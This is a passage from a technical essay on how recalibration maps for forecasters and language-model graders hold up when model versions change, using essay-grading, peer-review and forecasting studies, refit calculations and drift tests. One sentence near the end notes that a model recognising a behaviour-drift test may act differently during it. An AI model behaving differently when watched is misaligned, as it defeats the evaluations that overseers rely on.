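| Isotonic regression | 0.85 | 1.37 | 0.10 |

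Every map made Gemma's results worse. Mistral has by far the best result in the table, but it is meaningless because the new version gives nearly every proposal the same score, so a map can predict those scores by sending nearly every old score to that value. Choosing an upgrade by how well the old scores predict the new ones would have selected this broken grader.

### An upgrade that recalibration helped

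Zhang and Yang then tried OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which had played no part in designing the method. On the 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and the average score fell from 5.96 to 5.25. Recalibration seemed appropriate because GPT-5.5 still separated clean proposals from flawed ones and kept nearly the same order.

The shift was larger on 220 other proposals (0.73 standard deviations), and the two versions disagreed on 33% of them about whether the score reached a cut-off of 6. An isotonic map fitted on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their main results. The disagreement estimated from the anchors was only 12.5%, so an estimate from an anchor set can be too low as well as too high.

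The map did not help a user who wanted the best 30% of proposals, because an increasing map preserves their order and so leaves the same 66 at the top. Recalibration can help a user who applies a fixed cut-off instead.

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) shows that most upgrades make a model better on some items and worse on others, even when the average improves. Xu and Wu studied models answering questions rather than grading, but they asked each version each of 900 questions 50 times, so the differences are very unlikely to be noise. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on a set of hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 percentage points. The newer version was reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%.

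Whether an upgrade helps can depend on the prompt. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked successive models to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement with the human grades fell from 56% to 36% when the prompt asked for the grade directly, but rose from 39% to 45% when the prompt made the model work through a list of questions.

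Some upgrades barely change a grader's accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared how accurately four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax chose the better of two answers. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive releases, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

### Old corrections on new essay graders

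The maps so far convert one version's scores into another's. Schools would probably rather correct a grader towards human marks, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports the figures needed to work out how such a correction ages. Twelve models each scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All twelve had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below. Correlation, the usual measure of agreement, therefore did not show how harsh a model was.

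The study includes five changes of version. Suppose a school had corrected each old version by its average bias and kept the correction after the change:

| Change of version | Bias of old version | Bias of new version, uncorrected | Bias of new version with old correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
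| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 |

The last column also gives the size of the shift between versions (some figures are off by a point because of rounding). The shifts have no common direction, even within the Sonnet line. The old correction was out of date in all five cases. It was still better than no correction in three of them, though only barely for Sonnet 4.5, and worse than no correction for Nova and Llama. Nova 2 Lite was nearly unbiased, and the correction its predecessor needed would have made it 125 points too generous.

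Refitting takes only a small number of human-marked essays. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability, the second group would have appeared to score 133 points lower. Re-anchoring each version on 100 human-marked essays removed this false decline on average, and the remaining error was at most 13 points 95% of the time. Ten essays gave most of the benefit. Averaged over the models, the typical error on a single essay fell from 191 points to 167 with ten human-marked essays and to 160 with 100.

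No method reduced the error much further, because the rest of it is disagreement about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human marks but failed on Nova Lite's uncorrected scores. After correction, 10% of all essays still failed wrongly and another 16% passed wrongly. The human marks come from websites where students submit practice essays, so some of these errors may be in the marks themselves.

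Researchers cannot always keep using the old version. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when the provider withdrew it from that type of account.

### Peer review with five versions of Claude Opus

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports a much larger shift. It tested twenty models as reviewers of papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. The models used the conference's form, on which a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 means acceptance. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews of the main sample of 24 papers. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave a 3 or 4 to 82% of the papers, Opus 4.7 to 46%, Opus 4.8 to 54%, Opus 5 to 17% and Opus 5.5, released in September, to 12%.

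Twenty-four papers is a small sample, so Guo repeated the comparison in a preregistered test on 183 random papers. Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. Ninety-five papers went from accept to reject, and none went the other way. The acceptance rate of Google's Gemini fell by a similar amount between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model how many papers the conference accepts. Guo tried that and two other changes to the instructions.

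| Instructions | Opus 4.6 accepts | Opus 5.5 accepts | Gap on papers both reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a reminder that most papers are rejected | 82% | 12% | 68 points |
| No reminder | 95% | 21% | 74 points |
| "About 30% are accepted", so rate the top 30% at 3 or 4 | 92% | 12% | 79 points |
| Standard, with a one-line system prompt | 57% | 12% | 43 points |

Telling the models the acceptance rate widened the gap. In the biology study in the previous section, telling models the share of true hypotheses also did little to improve their calibration. Stating the rate may not help because a model that sees one paper at a time can't count how many it has already accepted.

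The two versions still broadly agreed about which papers were better. Guo asked each to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions, and on 57 papers their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.94 and 0.87 between two runs of the same version. A separate cut-off for each version therefore works better than a common one. When each version accepted the top 30% by its own percentiles, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 using the raw ratings. But this did not clearly bring either version closer to the human reviewers.

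Much of the drop in ratings came from the newer version finding more faults, most of them apparently real, and not just from a stricter threshold. Guo removed the scores from the written critiques and had a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rate the papers from the critiques alone. It accepted over a third of the papers based on Opus 4.6's critiques and 1% based on Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6's. GPT-6.1 Sol judged that the papers' text supported 83% of the weaknesses Opus 5.5 listed and 87% of those Opus 4.6 listed.

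### Checking a new version with anchors

Zhang and Yang turned their three kinds of change into a test to run before a new version scores anything important. It takes about 200 calls to the models:

1. If more than half the anchors get the same score, or the new version barely separates clean anchors from flawed ones, do not use it.
2. If the order of the anchors differs more between versions than between two runs of either version, rescore everything or keep the old version.
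3. If only the scale has moved, and more than 10% of anchors change sides at the cut-off, recalibrate.

Taken literally, the second step would have ruled out recalibration in all four upgrades for which they measured the noise between runs, because the order changed more than noise alone would explain. That includes GPT-5.5, for which they recommended recalibrating and where the rank correlation on the anchors was 0.85 between versions and about 0.9 between runs. The size of the excess is a more useful guide, and it was small for GPT and Qwen and large for Gemma.

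About 24 anchors were enough for graders that worked normally, provided the set included both clean and flawed items. Of the sets of eight anchors drawn without regard to quality, 62% could not be used to check whether the grader told good items from bad ones.

When a company uses a language model to grade its chatbot every day, a fall in the average grade could mean a worse chatbot or a harsher grader. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes mixing anchors, which are items with human labels, into the daily stream. The chatbot can't affect the anchors' scores, so if those scores change, the grader has changed. Li tested this on a real switch of grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one of them rescored after every five ordinary items, the method caught the switch in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot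 answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors rescored a quarter as often, it caught the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each.

Li also tested the common shortcut of running an ordinary significance test on the latest anchors each time a new score arrives. When nothing had changed, the shortcut wrongly signaled a change in 75% of the runs on chatbot answers, because each repeated test is another chance for a false alarm.

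The number of anchors needed depends on the smallest shift that matters. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the 19-point change between the Opus versions required about 100 essays. Anchors also assume that human standards don't change. If teachers began to care more about evidence and less about style, the labels would be out of date, and the method would wrongly attribute the resulting errors to the grader.

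### What carries over to forecasting

Forecasts can change in the same three ways. A shift in the average changes the intercept, and a few dozen items are enough to correct it. A change in the order of the forecasts changes their discrimination, which no map can repair. The closest forecasting case to bunching is DeepSeek, which gave many answers of exactly 0 or 100 on the cancer trials. A map still helped there because two values, unlike one, can separate likely events from unlikely ones.

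Keeping the items fixed also works in part for forecasting. Two versions of a forecasting model can answer the same open questions on the same day. A difference in their average forecasts would show, months before any question resolves, that the old correction may no longer fit, but it would not show which version is right.

When a new grading model orders items differently from the old one, no later event shows which order is better. People's marks are the only standard, and people disagree. Across 36,464 ICLR submissions, Guo found a rank correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of two others. Guo's reviewers can later be tested against the conference's decisions, due on 16 December 2026, but those are also human judgements. Forecasts, by contrast, can be checked against what happened. When a new forecasting model orders questions differently, the user doesn't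 need to restore the old order, because the Brier score on resolved questions will show which was better. The new map should be fitted to outcomes, and the old model's forecasts can be ignored.

Graders can be tested sooner than forecasters, and the test items stay usable for longer. A teacher can mark 100 essays this week, and a school can use them again to test the next version of the grader. Public items can leak into a grader's training data too. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers that it flagged as recognised, when about 5 acceptances would have been expected. A school can avoid this by keeping its essays private, whereas the resolved questions used to test one forecasting model may be in its successor's training data.

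## When to refit: the calculation and the warning signs

When a forecaster changes, the analyst has many outcomes for the old forecaster and few for the new one. A correction map fitted to the new forecaster is therefore noisier than the old map, which was fitted to a different forecaster. For a map that has only a slope, a short calculation shows how many new outcomes are needed before the new map is better.

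### The break-even number

Let x be a raw forecast on the log-odds scale, and let p be the true probability, which the correct slope would give. An old slope that is off by δ gets the log-odds wrong by δx. The calculation is simplest with log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. A small error e in the log-odds raises the expected log loss by about p(1 − p)e²/2. Putting δx in place of e and averaging over all forecasts gives

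cost of the old slope = Iδ²/2, where I is the average of p(1 − p)x²

I measures how much a typical outcome reveals about the slope. A forecast of 50% has x = 0 and reveals nothing, since any multiple of zero is zero. A slope fitted on m independent outcomes misses the correct one by a random amount with a variance of about 1/(mI). Putting this variance in place of δ² gives

cost of a new slope = I × 1/(mI) ÷ 2 = 1/(2m)

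So the new slope is better on average once

m > 1/(Iδ²)

Suppose half of the forecasts are 20% and half are 80%, and the correct slope is now 1.2. Events forecast at 80% then happen 84% of the time, and I is about 0.257. The last column assumes 50 outcomes a month.

| Old slope | Error δ | Outcomes needed before a new slope wins | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 0.53 | 14 | Just over a week |
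| 1.4 | 0.2 | 97 | Two months |
| 1.3 | 0.1 | 390 | Eight months |

If the old slope's error is half as large, it takes four times as many outcomes to justify a refit. A badly wrong correction is therefore soon worth replacing, but a slightly wrong one can stay in use for most of a year.

The formula is rough when m is small. With 14 outcomes, there is a 9% chance that every event goes the way the forecast leaned. When that happens, the fitted slope is infinite and the map turns every 80% into 100%. Anyone refitting on so few outcomes has to limit how far the slope can move.

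The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. The 791 outcomes in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* came from 355 distinct questions, because some questions asked about the same quantity on several dates. If outcomes come in groups of g with correlation ρ within each group, m outcomes are equivalent to about m/(1 + (g − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, it would take about 290 outcomes to match the 97 independent ones in the table.

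Each extra number in the map adds another 1/(2m) to the loss from refitting, so Platt scaling, which has a slope and an intercept, adds 1/m. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, also found that more flexible maps needed more labelled data. They corrected a model that chooses between options, fitting a separate map for each type of question. A slope-only map came close to its best result with 10 labelled items per type, whereas Platt scaling needed about 20 and isotonic regression about 80. Ten were enough partly because one type was far off, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 72%. A single slope for all types raised the overall calibration error from 0.073 to 0.173 because the types needed opposite corrections.

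### Using no correction while waiting

A slope of 1 means no correction, so the old map does harm when its slope is further from the correct slope than 1 is. An old map with a slope of 1.73 does harm when the correct slope is below about 1.37. The threshold in the first section was 1.34, calculated with the Brier score and only for forecasts of 70%.

This changes the advice for the first row of the table. If the correct slope is 1.2, the loss per forecast is about 0.036 with the old slope of 1.73 and about 0.005 with no correction. (The formula overstates large errors, and the exact loss with the old slope is 0.031.) A new slope beats the old one after 14 outcomes but needs 97 to beat no correction. It would be best to drop the old slope on the day of the change and wait about two months before fitting another.

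But the analyst doesn't know the new slope on that day. If it were 1.6, dropping the map would be a mistake. The analyst has to guess how much such changes usually move the slope, and past changes are the only evidence for that.

### Sharing strength across versions

The analyst can also combine the two maps. Suppose that the slopes of successive versions typically differ by τ. The best compromise is then a weighted average:

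slope = w × (slope fitted on new outcomes) + (1 − w) × (old slope)

w = m/(m + k), where k = 1/(Iτ²)

Here k is the break-even number for a typical change. The compromise adds an expected 1/(2(m + k)) to the loss per forecast, less than either map alone would add. If τ is 0.2, k is 97. After 97 outcomes, either map alone adds about 0.005 per forecast, and the average of the two adds half as much.

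*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) uses a weight of this form to combine two Platt scalings, one fitted to all past questions and one fitted only to questions of the same type. The second gets a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of outcomes for that type. For the forecasts in the example, 50 is the right constant if slopes typically differ by about 0.28.

Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses a similar method, hierarchical Platt scaling, which gives each question source its own offset. Fitting penalises large offsets, so a source with few outcomes stays close to the shared map. With Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, this improved scores slightly more than ordinary Platt scaling. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear gain from correction.

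Both works pool information across kinds of question, but the same formula could treat each model version as a group. A new version would start with the shared map and move away from it as its own outcomes came in. This helps only if versions resemble each other. The language-model forecasters described earlier had slopes from 0.48 to 2.27. If the slopes of successive versions differed by 0.9, k would be about 5, and the old map would be almost useless after a week.

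### When the forecaster drifts

A crowd or a market may change a little every month instead of all at once. Suppose the correct slope moves by r a month in one direction and λ outcomes arrive each month. The analyst fits the map on the last W months, so the average outcome is W/2 months old and the fitted slope lags by rW/2. The cost per forecast is

I(rW/2)²/2 + 1/(2λW)

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when

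W = (2/(λIr²))^(1/3)

With 50 outcomes a month and a drift of 0.05 a month, W is about four months. The table shows the best window in months for other values, again with I = 0.257.

| Outcomes per month | Drift of 0.02 a month | Drift of 0.05 a month | Drift of 0.10 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Because of the cube root, the window is not very sensitive to the inputs. Eight times as many outcomes only halve it. This helps because r is hard to measure.

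The window sets how much data each refit uses, and how often to refit is a separate choice. In the four-month case, the loss per forecast is 0.0038 with daily refits, 0.0045 with monthly refits and 0.0067 with quarterly refits. The loss rises because the map goes out of date between refits. Monthly refits therefore give most of the benefit of daily ones.

### Waiting for questions to resolve

These figures assume that the outcome is known as soon as the forecast is made. If questions take three months to resolve, the newest usable forecast is three months old. The best window shrinks to 2.7 months, but the average forecast in it is more than four months old, and the added error rises from 0.0038 to about 0.0098. A small correction is then no longer worth making. If the correct slope is 1.2, for example, leaving the forecasts uncorrected adds an error of only 0.005.

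Refitting on whatever has resolved so far shortens the delay but can bias the correction. Suppose an analyst asks 100 questions of the form "Will this happen within six months?", and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over that period. After three months, about 15 questions have resolved, all of them "yes". A correction fitted to these would push every forecast up. The analyst should use only questions whose deadline has passed, including those that resolved early.

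A vendor may replace a model before most of its forecasts can be scored. If questions take three months to resolve and a new version arrives every four months, each version has no outcomes for its first three months, and only a quarter of its forecasts have outcomes when the vendor replaces it.

To get around this, the analyst can give the new version questions that resolved between the end of its training data and its release. If that gap is three months and 50 suitable questions resolve each month, the analyst has 150 outcomes on the first day, enough to replace a slope that is off by 0.2. The method is less reliable if the new version uses web search, which can return pages written after the event. Murphy filtered search results by date and then had a second model remove pages that revealed later information. A third model audited the remaining results and flagged 1.5% of them, but about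 a fifth of the questions that used web search had at least one flagged page. The filter also discarded 30% of the harmless results.

### By the calendar or at each change

An analyst can refit every month on the last four months of outcomes without any information about the forecaster, but starting a new window at each announced change requires knowing its date. The next table shows the expected extra log loss per forecast, in thousandths, for both methods after a single sudden change, with 50 outcomes a month and no delay.

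| Months since the change | Slope falls from 1.73 to 1.2: last four months | Slope falls from 1.73 to 1.2: only data since the change | Slope falls from 1.3 to 1.2: last four months | Slope falls from 1.3 to 1.2: only data since the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | No data | 3.8 | No data |
| 1 | 23 | 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

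After a large change, the rolling window is much worse at first because it is still full of the old forecaster's outcomes. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* notes that weather corrections with rolling windows often get worse for a while after a model upgrade. After a small change, discarding the old data does more harm than the change. The weather test across the 2016 upgrade showed the same contrast between the mountains and the plains, where little changed.

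Refitting on a fixed schedule is enough for slow drift and small changes, but after a known large change, the analyst needs to decide immediately whether to keep using the old correction. The analyst can refit every month and also reduce the weight of older outcomes whenever a vendor announces a new version or a regulator changes the rules.

### Choosing a window after a break

An analyst may suspect a sudden change, which economists call a structural break, without knowing when it happened or how large it was. In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) proved that including some data from before a break in a regression can make forecasts more accurate, even though it biases the estimates. The best amount of earlier data is larger when the break is small, when little data has arrived since, and when the outcomes have become noisier.

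For a slope-only map, the same reasoning gives the best number of old outcomes to add to m new ones. Let c be m divided by the break-even number. If c is below one half, the analyst should use all the old outcomes. Otherwise, the best number is m/(2c − 1). When the slope has fallen from 1.4 to 1.2, the break-even number is 97, so the best number of old outcomes is 97 for 97 new ones and about 64 for 200 new ones.

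The rule needs the size of the break, which is the hard part. Pesaran and Timmermann compared five methods in simulations:

- Estimate the date of the break and use only later data.
- Estimate the date and the size, and calculate the best amount of earlier data.
- Try every possible starting date and keep the one that would have forecast the last quarter of the data best.
- Average the forecasts from all starting dates, giving more weight to those that did well on recent data.
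- Average the forecasts from all starting dates equally.

The second method is the best in theory, but it was usually slightly worse than simply discarding the old data because its estimates of the break were too poor. In samples of 100 observations with a small break after the 25th, the average estimate put the break at the 16th. With a large break after the 75th, the average estimate was the 62nd.

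Large breaks were easier to detect, and estimating their dates was worthwhile. For small breaks, the equal average of all starting dates did particularly well, and when nothing had changed it did only two or three percent worse than using all the data. An analyst could apply it to a correction map by fitting one map on the last month, another on the last two months and so on, and averaging the corrected forecasts. The simulations used linear regressions, so the exact percentages wouldn't carry over.

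### Updating after every outcome

Online Platt scaling adjusts its slope and intercept after each outcome, so it needs neither a window nor a refit date. Gupta and Ramdas start with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, which leaves forecasts unchanged. Each adjustment is a small step in a direction that would have reduced the log loss on the latest forecast. The steps become smaller as outcomes accumulate.

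They prove that, for any sequence of forecasts between 1% and 99%, the total log loss is close to that of the best single Platt scaling chosen in hindsight. The excess grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasts. The guarantee is weak for short records. For slopes up to about 2, it allows an excess of 0.38 per forecast over 1,000 forecasts, which is more than half the log loss of always answering 50% (0.69). Over a million forecasts, the allowed excess is below 0.001 per forecast.

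The method does much better in practice than the guarantee requires. In the first section's simulation of drifting inputs, it raised the model's accuracy on the last 500 points from 23.6% to 87.8% by fitting a negative slope, which reversed the model's forecasts. In the middle of the simulation, the model was wrong for some inputs and right for others, so no straight line could correct it, and accuracy rose only from 43% to 62%.

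Gupta and Ramdas sorted four real, public datasets to create drift, for example by ordering a bank's customers roughly by age. On these datasets, refitting Platt scaling at regular intervals, on all the data so far, did almost as well as updating it after every outcome. Refitting at intervals did much worse only in the artificial simulations. Replacing each corrected forecast with the frequency of events among similar past forecasts, as when the forecaster's 75% became 85% at the start of the first section, lowered the calibration error further in every experiment.

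In these experiments, each outcome arrived before the next forecast. Questions that take months to resolve would delay the updates just as they delay a refit. The method's steps also shrink as outcomes accumulate, so after thousands of them it adjusts slowly to a new model version. After an announced change, the analyst should restart the method from the old map or from no correction.

### Tests that allow daily checks

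An analyst who runs an ordinary significance test every day will get false alarms, as happened with the graders. Li avoids this with a betting test called an e-process. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets that the grader has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anybody looks. Li ran ten of these tests, one for each direction of change in five aspects of quality, and accepted a 10% overall risk of a false alarm, so the threshold for each was 100 units. A real change of version set off the alarm after the grader had scored about 500 ordinary items and rescored anchors about 100 times.

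The same test works for a correction map. Suppose the old slope turns 80% into 92%, and the gambler bets as if the uncorrected 80% were right. If the event happens, the gambler's money is multiplied by 80/92, or 0.87. If it doesn't, the money is multiplied by 20/8.3, or 2.4. If 92% is right, the gambler breaks even on average. If the event happens 84% of the time, the money grows and reaches 20 units after about 120 outcomes.

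That is far more than the 14 outcomes after which a new slope would beat the old one. In general, even a gambler who knows the correct slope needs about 6/(Iδ²) outcomes, six times the break-even number. An analyst who waits for a significant result before refitting will therefore wait much too long. The test is useful for discovering changes that nobody announced, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the old map still fits.

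### Signs that come before the outcomes

Some changes are visible in the forecasts themselves. If the old and new versions of a model answer the same 100 open questions, as the previous section suggested, the analyst can compare the spread of their log-odds as well as the average. If the two sets of forecasts correlate at 0.8, the ratio of the spreads is accurate to about 6%. Suppose the new version's log-odds are spread 1.3 times as widely. If it is bolder without knowing more, the correct slope falls from 1.73 to 1.33. If it is bolder because it knows more, 1.73 may still be right. A provisional slope of 1.5 would be off by about 0.2 in either case, and improving on it would take more than 100 outcomes.

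The comparison needs a measure of ordinary noise, which the analyst can get by running the old version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes the same check when it uses another model as a judge to compare the behaviour of two model versions. Two samples from a single version showed no difference, even though the judge makes mistakes. The judge doesn't have to be more capable than the models, but the analyst has to apply it to both in the same way. The test misses any change that the chosen questions don't cover, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently during it.

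Changes in the questions or the forecasters can also be warning signs. If the share of events that resolve "yes" rises, the correction needs a new intercept, and the rule given for Kalshi questions provides it without a refit. A change in the mix of topics matters when topics need different slopes. For a survey or a platform, the list of participants shows how many are new. News of a change in pay, fees or rules can also come long before the outcomes are known.

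### The six cases compared

The table lists a main example for each kind of forecaster. How much of the old correction still held depended on the size of the change, and advance warning helped only when someone could act on it.

| Forecaster | What changed | Was there a warning? | How much of the correction survived? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather models | ECMWF refined its grid in 2016 | Yes, services announce upgrades and can run both versions side by side | Most of it. For two years, old data still beat a daily refit in flat country, but not in the mountains | Recompute past forecasts with the new model, or mix old and new data |
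| Stock analysts | New rules on pay and research, 2000 to 2003 | Yes, the settlement was public two years before the outcomes | None. Subtracting the old bias made forecasts worse than leaving them alone | Drop the old correction when the rules change, and refit when companies have reported |
| Forecasting crowds | New members, and superforecasters trading in a new market | Yes, the platform knows who takes part | In the superforecaster market, 80% of the possible gain | Refit each season on all past seasons, or use a fixed slope of √3 |
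| Prediction markets | New topics, traders and fees | Yes for topics and fees, but not for traders | It depends on the topic. A correction fitted mostly to politics becomes harmful once sports dominate | Fit a separate map for each topic |
| Language models as forecasters | New questions and new versions | Not always. Google switched one Gemini version without the user asking | About half of the gain on a different set of questions, and less than nothing on Kalshi. The effect of a new version alone is unmeasured | Fit on questions that resolved after the training data ended, adjust the intercept, and give the old map less weight as outcomes arrive |
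| Language models as graders | New versions | Not always, and the old version may be withdrawn | For essays, the old correction beat no correction in three of five changes and did harm in two | Rescore 25 to 100 anchor items before using the new version |
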